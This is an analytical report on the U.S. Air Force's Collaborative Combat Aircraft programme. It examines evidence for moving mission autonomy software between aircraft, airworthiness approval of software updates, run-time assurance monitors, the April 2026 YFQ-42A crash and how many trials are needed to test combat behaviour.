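The Air Force intends to choose one primary software supplier for two different aircraft, so the winning product has to fly both. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026), the June 2026 contracts also rely on A-GRA to let the Air Force move any supplier's software between aircraft. But by 5 December 2026, neither the Air Force nor the companies had publicly reported flying the same product on both Increment 1 aircraft. The evidence for portability comes from flights of one product on several other aircraft, and from flights in which one aircraft switched software in the air.

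### The February 2026 validation

On 12 February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it was validating A-GRA on both prototypes, with Collins's Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. It said that both suppliers "have started semi-autonomous flight testing", but only Sidekick had flown. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported at the time that Anduril and Shield AI had yet to make a joint flight; they made one 12 days later.

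According to General Atomics' account in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the crew activated Sidekick from a ground console. A human operator then sent mission commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours. Ryan Bunge of Collins said the software could immediately support "a broad spectrum of combat-relevant behaviors", but he did not list them. Four hours is long enough to expose some faults that build up slowly, such as a program that gradually runs out of memory. The flight is weaker evidence of how Sidekick would perform without an operator on the ground sending commands.

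The YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind over the Mojave Desert on 24 February. It took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and worked through test cards (written lists of manoeuvres and checks). These included changes to the mission in flight and "initial operational behaviors", according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Anduril's Lattice then repeated the test points before the aircraft landed. The public accounts do not include the flight's length or who supervised it.

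Most of these details come from companies with a commercial interest, but Colonel Helfrich confirmed the switch and said that Sidekick and Hivemind had both "performed as expected". Lieutenant Colonel Jensen's comments to Air & Space Forces Magazine suggest that those expectations were basic. He said his unit was treating the software much like a student pilot, checking first that it could fly, stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft.

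The February flights show that two aircraft makers and two outside software companies can build to the same standard, but not that either outside product can run on a different aircraft. Both flights would have gone just as well if Sidekick had been extensively adjusted for the YFQ-42A and Hivemind for the YFQ-44A. The YFQ-44A did accept a second product, but that product came from the aircraft's own maker.

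### Swaps on other aircraft

The General Atomics MQ-20 had already switched between Hivemind and an unnamed government-owned program, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). In one respect this is better evidence than the YFQ-44A switch, because neither product belonged to the aircraft's maker. Hivemind flew the MQ-20 at least twice in 2025. The February flight mainly checked that the software worked with the A-GRA interfaces, and in June the aircraft scored a simulated air-to-air kill.

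Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ is a test aircraft on which other companies can try out their mission autonomy software. It is a Model 437 jet, made by Northrop Grumman's subsidiary Scaled Composites, and it carries a test pilot. Northrop Grumman says testing on it costs less than testing on a fully uncrewed aircraft, according to EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight*.

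In March 2026, Hivemind commanded Talon IQ through a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before Northrop Grumman's own Prism took over (Wolfe, 2026, *With an Eye To CCA Increment 2, Talon IQ Conducts Test Flight*). The integration conformed to A-GRA's interfaces, according to The Aviationist (2026). In Seapower's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ Flies Shield AI’s Hivemind Software*, Christian Gutierrez of Shield AI said it showed that Hivemind could move to new aircraft "with minimal modification". He did not quantify "minimal", and a count of the engineering hours, or of the settings and lines of code changed, would have made the claim much more useful.

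Talon IQ flew again on 15 April, for three hours. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the test pilot took it to altitude and handed control to Prism. The aircraft then flew with software from Accelint and Applied Intuition before returning to Prism.

Dan Salluce of Northrop Grumman described something narrower than the software swap in the headline. He said Prism, "while making its decisions", loaded combat air patrol skills from the two other companies. Prism stayed in charge of the mission while those skills did part of the work. The flight is therefore good evidence that another company's skill can run inside Northrop Grumman's core, which matters if the Air Force wants to buy skills separately. It provides little evidence about whether either company could replace Prism altogether.

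### Which pairings have flown

Press coverage of the February tests seems contradictory. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that Sidekick and Hivemind "have flown aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril". But in the same article, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said the Air Force had paired his company with Anduril for flight and that Hivemind flew the General Atomics CCA in simulation. The magazine added that Hivemind had flown the MQ-20.

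For Hivemind, the two statements are consistent if "aircraft from General Atomics" includes the MQ-20. Hivemind has flown one aircraft from each maker, but the MQ-20 is not a CCA. The summary of the article on Open Arsenal, the government portal, omits this distinction and refers to both makers' "prototypes", so readers could easily conclude that Hivemind had flown the YFQ-42A.

Bradley is the better source because he works for the company and had a strong commercial reason to mention such a flight. His article, *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), supports the same conclusion. He counts more than 20 aircraft types with Hivemind and names four, including the MQ-20 and Talon IQ. He mentions the YFQ-44A flight separately and does not mention the YFQ-42A.

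The MQ-20 is also a poor substitute for the YFQ-42A. Rogoway traces the YFQ-42A's design to General Atomics's Gambit family, though the magazine describes it as based on the MQ-20. Even if the magazine is right, the two jets could differ in turning performance, fuel use and sensors.

The magazine's statement is less well supported for Sidekick. Sidekick might have flown Anduril's aircraft during its classified development, but no public account names the aircraft it flew then. The Air Force probably required Collins, like Shield AI, to be able to fly both CCA designs in simulation.

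The table shows what was publicly known as of 5 December 2026. "Unknown" means there is no clear public evidence of either a flight or a simulation.

| Aircraft | Sidekick | Hivemind | Lattice | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A (General Atomics) | Flown | Simulated only | Unknown | Unknown |
| FQ-44A (Anduril) | Unknown | Flown | Flown | Unknown |
| YFQ-48A (Northrop Grumman) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
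| Talon IQ (Northrop Grumman) | Unknown | Flown | Unknown | Flown |
| MQ-20 (General Atomics) | Unknown | Flown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two rows matter most for choosing a primary supplier. They contain six pairings of an Increment 1 aircraft with a funded product (Sidekick, Hivemind or Lattice). Three pairings have flown, one has been through simulation, and the status of the other two is unknown.

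Events since the spring have added little to the table. Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, reported in October that the YFQ-48A had flown, but a new jet can make its first flights on flight autonomy alone. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, reported that Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October. These were probably Anduril aircraft, given the Air Force's earlier pairing. If any of them was an FQ-42A, Hivemind has already flown both designs and the table is out of date. The flights missing from the table may also have taken place in secret, as Sidekick's early flights did.

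Hivemind's flights are still the best public evidence that mission autonomy software can move between different aircraft. It has flown jets from General Atomics, Northrop Grumman and Anduril, as well as target drones and a version of the Lakota helicopter. A product tied closely to one airframe probably could not have done that.

However, "Hivemind" is a product name, and two aircraft that use it may not run the same code. When Honeywell used Hivemind to develop a drone's autonomy this year, Shield AI's software handled basics such as route planning, and Honeywell's engineers built their own model for detecting and tracking targets, Terrill reports. The Air Force needs to know how much of a product stays the same when it moves to another aircraft. If the route planner moves unchanged but engineers have to rewrite the combat tactics, the Air Force saves much less than the list of aircraft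 suggests.

### Hours, weeks and months

Estimates of how long it takes to move software range from hours to more than a year. They cover different amounts of work.

| Time | Aircraft | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hours rather than months" | Any compliant aircraft | Swapping software between aircraft, with no start or finish defined | Open Arsenal |
| Weeks | Any new aircraft | Integrating Hivemind, with no finish defined | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
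| 6 weeks | A Honeywell multirotor drone | From the engineers' first training on Hivemind to the first autonomous flight | Terrill |
| 3 months | Airbus DT25 target drone | Integrating Hivemind | Defense Daily |
| "Several months" | YFQ-44A | Joint work by Anduril and Shield AI, up to shortly before the first flight | The Aviationist |
| 16 months | BQM-177A target drone | A Navy project up to a mission beyond the operator's sight | NAVAIR |

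These figures cover at least three jobs. **Loading** means copying software already adapted to the aircraft onto the aircraft's computer and checking that it starts and exchanges messages. **Integrating** means adapting the software to the aircraft. Engineers give it the aircraft's turning limits and fuel consumption, connect it to the sensors, and fix whatever goes wrong. **Qualifying** means gathering enough evidence for the Air Force to approve the combination for a particular use.

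The portal's figure of "hours" is plausible for loading the software. Open Arsenal gives no measurement to support it, but the figure is similar to Colonel Dayton's laboratory result for swapping an operator's display.

Bradley's "weeks" refer to integrating the software on a new aircraft, which he says Shield AI does faster each time. The quick upgrades he promises are probably easier, because the software is already on the aircraft. Integration on the YFQ-44A took months. Its engineers ran software-in-the-loop simulations, in which the real code flies a simulated aircraft, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the code runs on the kind of equipment that the real aircraft carries. Anduril called the work "a significant technical endeavor" that A-GRA had made quicker, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). The YFQ-44A was still a new design, so the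 engineers may have spent some of those months on problems that a mature aircraft would not have.

The longest and shortest measured times are both poor guides to how long the work would take on a CCA. The longest, the Navy's 16 months, included work on the control laws that let the BQM-177A fly itself. On a CCA, the aircraft's maker supplies those control laws as flight autonomy. The shortest, Honeywell's six weeks, ended when a multirotor drone flew by itself, and the team then spent another three months on its target-detection model.

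None of these figures clearly includes full qualification for combat. If integration took six weeks, qualification five months and loading four hours (all invented figures), the first move to a new aircraft would take about six and a half months. Reinstalling the same version on that aircraft later would take only four hours. An official could therefore truthfully say that a move takes hours, a supplier weeks and a squadron half a year, because each is counting different steps.

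Calendar time also doesn't show how much labour a project used. Two engineers working for 26 weeks use 52 engineer-weeks, while 50 engineers working for six weeks use 300. Measured by calendar time, the second project would be more than four times as fast, but it would use nearly six times as much labour. For a fair comparison, suppliers would have to report both calendar time and engineer-weeks.

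The Air Force can rely on the hours figure in bargaining only if it keeps a rival's product integrated and qualified on each aircraft. If it lets the rival's version fall out of date, switching will require the longer job of integrating and qualifying it again.

### What changing software in flight shows

Four things can go wrong when one mission autonomy product hands an aircraft to another:

- Both products may send instructions at once, so that the aircraft receives two conflicting routes.
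- Neither may send any, so that the aircraft carries on towards a boundary with nothing planning its next turn.
- The new product may start with old information, such as the aircraft's position five minutes earlier, and ask for a sudden turn to correct an error that does not exist.
- The pilot or operator may still believe that the first product is in charge.

Separating mission autonomy from flight autonomy makes these problems easier to manage. The flight autonomy keeps the aircraft level and on course during the swap. It can also stop accepting instructions from the outgoing product at a set moment and check the incoming product's first instruction before following it. A successful swap shows that the interface works with both products and that the hand-over is safe under the test conditions.

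Those conditions were fairly undemanding in February. Hivemind had finished its test cards before Lattice took over, and Lattice started the same list again, so it did not have to continue a half-finished task. If the switch had come midway through the patrol in the earlier example, Lattice would have needed the remaining patrol time, both forbidden zones, the radar tracks and the pilot's latest order. A-GRA could define messages for passing on all of this, but the February flight did not clearly test them.

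Both products were also ready before the swap began, and the software packages on Talon IQ's April flight were likewise queued in advance. The speed of a swap in the air therefore measures only how long it takes to activate a product, not the earlier loading and integration.

Readers can tell little about relative performance from the test points, because neither company published scores. Two products can both pass a patrol test even if one keeps its radar on the threat for 90% of each lap and the other for 60%.

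The public accounts also do not report trials of the hand-over under jamming or after damage. Jamming could cut off the operator halfway through a switch, leaving them unsure which product was flying the aircraft. A damaged wing could lower the aircraft's turning limit below the one engineers had given the incoming software. The flight autonomy should reject turns that are too tight, but a product that keeps requesting them may perform badly.

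The hardest thing to see from outside is how much a team tailored the software to the aircraft before the flight. A smooth flight looks the same whether the team changed a short file of aircraft data or rewrote half the planner. Shield AI knew months in advance which aircraft Hivemind would fly, and worked with that aircraft's engineers. This is sensible engineering, and the Air Force should expect some of it with any new pairing of software and aircraft.

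### A test that would settle it

The most direct test would be to fly Sidekick and Hivemind on both Increment 1 aircraft, with the same tasks and a frozen version of each product. Engineers could change the file that describes the aircraft, but not the code that chooses tactics. Government testers would record every change and the hours it took. They would also choose the tasks on the day, so that neither supplier could prepare for specific ones.

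Comparing a product's scores on the two aircraft would not be enough by itself, because one aircraft might simply be better at the task. Using both products solves this. Let H be Hivemind's score and S Sidekick's, with the aircraft's number beside each. The average advantage that a product gets from flying on its original partner's aircraft is

home advantage = ½ [(H44 − H42) + (S42 − S44)]

Suppose the score is the percentage of a patrol during which the radar covers the threat.

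| | FQ-42A | FQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| Hivemind | 80 | 90 |
| Sidekick | 88 | 82 |

The home advantage is ½ [(90 − 80) + (88 − 82)], or 8 points. If a better radar on the FQ-42A added 5 points to both products' scores on that aircraft, the first difference would fall by 5 and the second would rise by 5, leaving the result at 8. A result near zero would mean that the software performs about as well on the other aircraft as on its home aircraft. A large result would suggest that tailoring still matters, though it might also occur because a product's tactics happen to suit one aircraft.

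Fewer than 30 flights could be enough to detect an 8-point home advantage. If scores for the same pairing vary between flights with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the home advantage is 10/√n, where n is the number of flights per pairing. Seven flights per pairing, or 28 in all, would reduce the standard error to about 3.8 points, less than half of the 8-point effect. A smaller home advantage would take more flights to detect, and simulation could help choose the most informative tasks.

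The testers should then repeat some flights with a broken radio link, a failed sensor and a swap in the middle of a task. The hardest version would add an aircraft that the suppliers had not seen, such as an Increment 2 design. The suppliers would receive only the published standard and the aircraft maker's data sheet, and would have a fixed number of weeks to prepare. If a product could fly that aircraft well without months of help from the aircraft's maker, the Air Force's claim would be hard to dispute.

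The current competition may produce only part of this evidence. The primary supplier will have to make its software work on both Increment 1 aircraft, but the Air Force does not have to fly the losing products on both, or publish how much work any of them needed. The fly-off planned for about 2029 would be a good time for the full comparison, if the losing companies have kept their products up to date.

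## Can the software be updated without certifying the aircraft again?

The Air Force separated mission autonomy from flight autonomy so that an aircraft's airworthiness approval could remain valid when its mission software was updated. Even an aircraft that keeps the same mission software supplier for years will receive new versions of the software throughout its life. If each version required a new assessment of whether the aircraft is safe to fly, the Air Force could not respond quickly to new enemy tactics.

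Official documents describe the effect in different words.

| Date | Standard | Effect of updates on airworthiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A-GRA | "Minimizes" impacts | U.S. Air Force |
| June 2026 | A-GRA | "Reduced" impacts | Liu and Noble |
| June 2026 | AMS GRA | "No" impacts | Liu and Noble |
| July 2026 | Both | Updates "without impacting airworthiness" | Air Force Life Cycle Management Center |

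A difference in risk partly reconciles the two wordings of June 2026. Mission autonomy chooses where the aircraft goes, so a fault in it can endanger the aircraft in more ways than a fault in a new radar program under AMS GRA. A month later, however, the announcement of the standards' release applied the stronger wording to both.

### What isolation requires

The flight autonomy and mission autonomy need separate computing resources, and the simplest solution is to use two computers. If they share one, its operating system has to divide it into partitions, each with its own memory and a fixed share of the processor's time. For example, if the flight autonomy needs 5 milliseconds to recalculate the position of the control surfaces and must do so every 20 milliseconds, the schedule reserves those 5 milliseconds in every cycle, even when the mission autonomy is stuck in a loop. Without the reservation,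 a slow new planner could delay the flight controls, so a change of tactics could affect safety. The partitions may still share power, cooling or a network, so engineers have to check those too.

The interface between them also has to be narrow. Mission autonomy can only send requests, and it must have no way to alter the flight autonomy's files. The flight autonomy must also discard faulty messages and keep flying the aircraft, for example if a bug makes the mission autonomy request a height of minus 200 feet or send the same request a thousand times a second.

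Limits on the flight side catch requests that make sense but would harm the aircraft, like the overly tight turn in the patrol example. "To protect the aircraft, you put all the limits on the commands," David Alexander, president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, told Trimble (2026) in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. These limits are harder to program than a single maximum because the autopilot has to scale the commands with speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a jet whose wings could produce lift of six times its weight at 450 knots could produce only 1.5 times its weight at 225. A turn at three times the force of gravity might be safe at 450 knots but stall the aircraft at 225.

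The aircraft also needs a fallback for when the mission software stops. The flight autonomy might monitor a regular "still running" signal from that software, circle at a safe height after two seconds without one, and fly home by a stored route if the signal does not return. This keeps the aircraft airworthy, but it may be a poor choice in combat, where a circling jet is an easy target. An update could therefore pass every flight-safety test even if it crashed every 20 minutes, which would make it useless.

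Colonel Helfrich has cited the YFQ-44A's mid-air software switch as proof that A-GRA allows changes "very quickly, even in flight", according to a transcript from the Air & Space Forces Association. The aircraft landed safely afterwards, so its flight autonomy kept working through a complete change of mission software. The switch does not show how soon the Air Force could approve a version finished the night before.

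### Run-time assurance

Limits on single commands do not catch every danger, because a series of individually harmless commands can still bring an aircraft too close to the ground. Engineers address this with run-time assurance, in which a monitor simple enough to verify thoroughly watches a controller that is too complex for that, and overrides it when the aircraft nears a safety limit. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001.

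Crewed fighters already use a form of run-time assurance. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the pilot is the complex controller in this arrangement, and that the monitor contains no machine learning. On a CCA, mission autonomy would take the pilot's place. The paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about how neural networks behave. The standards body ASTM has published recommendations for certifying systems that use run-time assurance.

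Suppose a CCA must stay above 5,000 feet. The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches that height, because a descending jet needs room to level out. It should take over at

takeover height = floor + dt + d²/2a + margin

where d is the rate of descent, t the delay before the aircraft responds, and a the upward acceleration that it can achieve. At 450 knots in a 10-degree dive, the aircraft descends at about 132 feet per second. With a delay of one second, an upward acceleration of 32.2 feet per second squared (1 g more than level flight needs) and a margin of 100 feet, the sum is

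5,000 + 132 + 271 + 100 = 5,503 feet

If the aircraft is still diving at 5,503 feet, the monitor ignores the mission autonomy's requests and levels the aircraft. At twice the rate of descent, the monitor would have to act at about 6,450 feet. In level flight it would not interfere until 5,100 feet, so the mission autonomy can patrol at 5,200.

The monitor's calculation doesn't depend on why the mission autonomy is diving the aircraft, so it would stay the same if a supplier replaced a rule-based planner with a neural network. This is the best technical argument for letting mission software change without reassessing the whole aircraft.

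The protection works only while the monitor is independent of the mission autonomy. If the mission autonomy supplied the monitor's height reading, an update that corrupted the reading would also disable the protection. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) makes the general point that the monitor needs a higher level of assurance than the software it watches. Any code that prepares the monitor's data may need that higher level too, so engineers have to decide carefully which code belongs with the monitor.

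A monitor also needs a rule that engineers can write down, which is easy for "stay above 5,000 feet" but hard for "do not fly into a trap." Simple rules can conflict, for instance when the floor monitor commands a climb and another aircraft is directly above. Software that weighs such risks against each other may become as complex as the controller it supervises, and as hard to verify.

### What the airworthiness rules require

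The Defense Department defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular aircraft configuration to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), an instruction with an amending memorandum, ties each approval to that configuration, its use and its operating environment. A change to the function of in-service software counts as a modification, so a mission update enters the airworthiness process even if it poses no danger.

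The U.S. Air Force's *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024) sets out two decisions that determine how far the airworthiness process for a modification goes. The program's chief engineer first decides whether anyone would have to verify the change against the Defense Department's technical criteria for airworthiness. If not, the process ends with a description of the change, a statement that it is unrelated to airworthiness, and a signature from the appropriate authority.

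If the change is related to airworthiness, engineers assess its hazards. A change whose worst risk is "serious" or "high" goes to the U.S. Air Force's Technical Airworthiness Authority, an independent engineering official. For most lower risks, Air Force guidance lets delegated engineers approve the change and authorise flight.

A new format for post-flight reports would probably be unrelated to airworthiness. A patrol pattern at heights and speeds that the aircraft already flies might also be unrelated, if engineers have shown that the flight side can contain whatever the mission autonomy requests. But a tactic that sends the jet down a valley at 300 feet changes how the Air Force uses the aircraft, and the approval covers use as well as design.

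One flight authorisation can cover several configurations if the assessment behind it included them. That does not obviously extend to software that hasn't been written yet. For the Air Force's plan to work, engineers would have to treat the mission autonomy as untrusted during the original assessment and show that the aircraft remains safe whatever the software outputs. They would then only have to check that later versions still meet the assumptions that assessment made about the software.

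"Reduced" is therefore the most accurate official wording. Many updates could leave the approval intact, but someone still has to determine whether each one does. The Air Force reissued the main instruction in June 2025, so some details may have changed. The Air Force Test Center has since allowed its delegated chief engineers to issue flight releases for modifications that comply with the criteria. This shortens the queue, but the modifications still have to be checked.

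### From a complaint to the fleet

Suppose Air Force operators fly a patrol in a strong wind, and the CCA drifts so far off its oval track that its radar covers the threat for less of each lap. This is realistic, since Helfrich said in February that the program was still learning how to account for wind.

The complaint starts with the Experimental Operations Unit. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen says his people deal with the software suppliers almost daily. During the April exercise at Edwards, they also took over jobs from Anduril's staff, from weapons loading to managing data after the flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. Engineers need that data because they can diagnose little from a complaint that "it drifted". At early demonstrations, software engineers had to search through code to explain what the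 autonomy had done, which Jensen thought would never work in a pilots' debrief. In this case, the recording shows that the planning software did not account for wind.

An engineer at the supplier adds wind to the calculation and flies the same patrol in simulation, then repeats it with stronger and weaker winds.

Next come regression tests, which repeat old missions to check whether the change broke something that used to work. For example, the new planner might start its turns earlier and clip a forbidden zone that the old one avoided. Running in real time, 100 computers can finish 2,000 stored missions of 10 minutes each in 200 minutes.

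A security team then checks what is in the new version, including any code from outside the company, and an official authorises its use. The program's engineers determine airworthiness and, if necessary, issue a new flight release. A maintainer can load the software only after these steps are complete.

Loading new software onto the aircraft is the quickest step. In March 2026, the start-up Defense Unicorns updated software on an F-22 in minutes, its chief executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*. One of the company's tools manages a squadron's updates from a tablet, and its systems can work without an internet connection. That would suit CCA at scattered bases. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* describes an exercise in Nevada in which a unit practised operating that way.

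Jensen's "dream" is to complete the sequence overnight and have a new software load ready by morning, but he says this "might be a little ways off". If the complaint arrives at 4 p.m. and the aircraft flies again at 7 a.m., the team has 15 hours. Diagnosis and coding might take six and the tests four. That leaves five hours in the middle of the night for the security and airworthiness decisions, and one unexplained test failure could use up all five.

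The Air Force has not announced how often it releases new CCA mission software. Its older aircraft can go 18 months between updates, according to General John Lamontagne, the vice chief of staff. The best measured improvement is on the T-7A, a crewed trainer, where the 2024 airworthiness memorandum credits a streamlined approval process with a 77% improvement in software update time. If that means 77% less time, a 100-day update would now take 23 days. The memorandum attributes the gain to a simpler way of accepting risk on contractor-owned aircraft and does not mention isolated software. Reforming approvals for CCA may save as much time as the architecture does.

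Whenever an update changes the autonomy's behaviour, some of the pilots' experience with it becomes out of date. That experience matters because, according to Helfrich, pilots wanted to control less once they had seen the autonomy perform a task hundreds of times in simulation. A weekly release with a short list of changes might serve a squadron better than a new version every morning.

The unit's approval of a fix is also separate from formal testing. General White told reporters that he prefers to call the unit's flying "operator orientation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Operators can confirm that the aircraft now holds its track in the wind, but they may never encounter the rare conditions in which the new code fails.

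### The crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics announced the same day that it had paused flights and begun an investigation (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

The aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy. The fault was therefore on the side that isolation is meant to protect.

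Alexander told Trimble that the company had designed this autopilot for a fighter's hard turns. The standard autopilot on its long-endurance drones had flown about 9.3 million hours and nearly 700,000 sorties, while the new one had flown about 43 times. Even 43 flawless flights would not have been enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that appears in one flight in 15.

The new autopilot works by "inversion". It starts with the required motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that would produce it, so errors in the model cause errors in the control movements. In an invented example, 30,000 newtons of lift act 0.3 metres behind the assumed centre of gravity. This pushes the nose down with a turning force of 9,000 newton-metres, and the autopilot sets the tail to cancel it. If the true centre of gravity is 0.1 metres further back, the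 lift produces only 6,000 newton-metres, and the tail's excess 3,000 pushes the nose up. The autopilot can correct some of this as it senses the aircraft's response, but just after takeoff it has little time or height in which to do so. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of the real error.

The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. On 21 May, 45 days after the crash, General Atomics announced that the YFQ-42A was flying again. In the meantime, ground tests continued, and the Experimental Operations Unit continued its exercise with Anduril's aircraft.

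Helfrich argued in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". There is a good case for this, since a test crash with no pilot aboard doesn't kill a pilot, and this one exposed the fault before the production order in June. But the Air Force could also have cited a spring without crashes as validation, so the crash alone is poor evidence for the policy. A better test would be whether the program keeps finding serious faults before hundreds of aircraft have them.

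The policy resembles the approach in the 2024 airworthiness memorandum. For major programs, senior acquisition officials accept the design's high risks once before the first flight, and the test organisation then manages risk during the campaign. Airworthiness engineers continue their assessments, which the memorandum says should "inform, rather than interrupt" testing. This saves time, but it relies more on the engineers' willingness to stop a flight when they find a new risk.

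Separating mission autonomy from flight autonomy keeps faults in the mission autonomy away from the flight controls, but it doesn't remove faults already in the flight autonomy. The flight software was not settled when the aircraft crashed, although Air & Space Forces Magazine had said shortly before that it was "already settled" and that suppliers could therefore update their AI pilots without worrying about the aircraft's safety.

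An error there can also weaken the protections against the mission autonomy. In the altitude-floor example, suppose the aircraft is heavier than the monitor's calculations allow for and can achieve only half the expected upward acceleration. The monitor still takes over at 5,503 feet, as designed, but the aircraft now loses 673 feet before it levels out at 4,830 feet, well below the floor.

The aircraft's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and fires missiles. An AIM-120, the missile that the YFQ-42A fired later in the year, weighs about 350 pounds. Even a tactical change in a mission update, such as altering the order in which a CCA fires its missiles, could leave the aircraft with a load that the flight autonomy's engineers had never tested.

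### Approvals that an update can still trigger

An armed aircraft needs other approvals besides airworthiness. If an update changes when the aircraft opens its weapons bay or sends a release command, weapons safety engineers have to examine it. The weapons also have their own software. Liu and Noble describe a government laboratory that independently verifies munitions built to the open weapons standard, and they call its work necessary for safety-critical parts. A-GRA does not remove these checks. Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous weapon systems to be tested again after changes, to confirm that their safety features still work.

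Two updates of the same size could therefore take very different amounts of time. The correction for wind might need little more than simulation and a signature, while a one-line change to how the software ranks targets could require weeks of tests. Suppliers could make testing easier by keeping weapons functions in separate skills, so that a patrol fix leaves them untouched and testers can focus on what changed.

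Every update also needs protection against tampering, because an attacker could use the same fast delivery route to install malicious software. The usual defence is a digital signature. The supplier or the government signs the approved file with a secret key, and the aircraft rejects any file whose signature does not match. The aircraft should also reject old versions with known weaknesses, even though their signatures are genuine, unless an authorised person needs to go back to one.

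A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is safe. An attacker who broke into a supplier's systems could insert malicious code before anyone signed the file. Isolation would limit the damage, since the code could not directly move the control surfaces, but it could still request flyable routes that took the aircraft away from its patrol or towards the enemy.

Delay also creates security risks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that jamming of satellite navigation around the Persian Gulf was forcing operators to reprogram aircraft. A long security review could leave the fleet exposed to a weakness that engineers had already fixed.

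Open Arsenal promises updates "across the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously", so a new fault that the tests missed would reach every aircraft at once. Many aircraft carry three or four copies of a critical computer so that the others can outvote one that fails. This helps against a broken part, but identical copies of faulty software will all give the same wrong answer. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where engineers regard such shared faults as the main concern and use different designs to defend against them.

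In a fleet of 500 aircraft, the Air Force could load an update onto five first, then 50 more, and then the other 445 only after a period without trouble. In wartime it might not have time for that. If a second supplier's software were already approved on both types of aircraft, the Air Force could use it while engineers fixed the first supplier's.

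## How combat behaviour is tested before it is trusted

A software update can leave a CCA safe to fly but make it fight worse. Engineers can specify most of the limits on safe flight, but they cannot specify how to win an air battle. Testers therefore have to observe the software in a limited number of situations and judge how far the results apply to situations they did not try.

### Why good tactics are harder to establish

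If a jet handles well at 300 knots and at 350, it will almost certainly handle well at 325, so flight testers can cover its whole range of speeds and altitudes in a manageable number of flights. Tactics are harder to test this way because a small change in the situation can change the right response. For example, if an enemy fighter appears at 39 miles instead of 41, the right response may change from attacking to turning away.

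Even a crude description of one mission produces a great many cases to test. For example, testers might vary nine factors in a patrol where a CCA meets enemy aircraft.

| What varies | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft | 4 |
| Their height | 5 |
| Their direction of approach | 8 |
| Their speed | 3 |
| Their type of missile | 3 |
| Strength of jamming | 3 |
| Friendly aircraft nearby | 4 |
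| Weather | 3 |
| The CCA's remaining fuel and missiles | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 207,360 starting positions. A hundred computers, each running a 10-minute mission in real time, could test them all in about two weeks. But the enemy also makes choices during the fight. If it picks one of five actions every minute, each starting position leads to almost 10 million fights, and the same computers would need about 385,000 years.

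Enemies study their opponents and can exploit predictable behaviour. If CCA always abandoned a patrol when a missile came within 20 miles, an enemy could fire a cheap missile early just to clear the area. A success rate measured in tests therefore applies only to opponents that behave roughly like those in the tests.

Retraining a neural network for one task can change how it performs others. Test results from the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one, even for tasks nobody meant to change.

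### What 3,000 clean trials would prove

Suppose the Air Force wants to know that the software makes a serious tactical error in fewer than 1 engagement in 1,000. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a rate that high would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

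n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So they need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740.

Flying 3,000 trial engagements would take 100 weeks at three engagements per flight and ten flights a week. In that time, a supplier that released four versions a year would have changed the software seven times.

The result would also hold only for the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose the software fails in 1 engagement in 5,000 without jamming and 1 in 20 with it. If testers use jamming in 1% of trials, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, well within the target. If an enemy used jamming in 30% of engagements in a war, the same software would fail about 1.5% of the time, more than 20 times as often.

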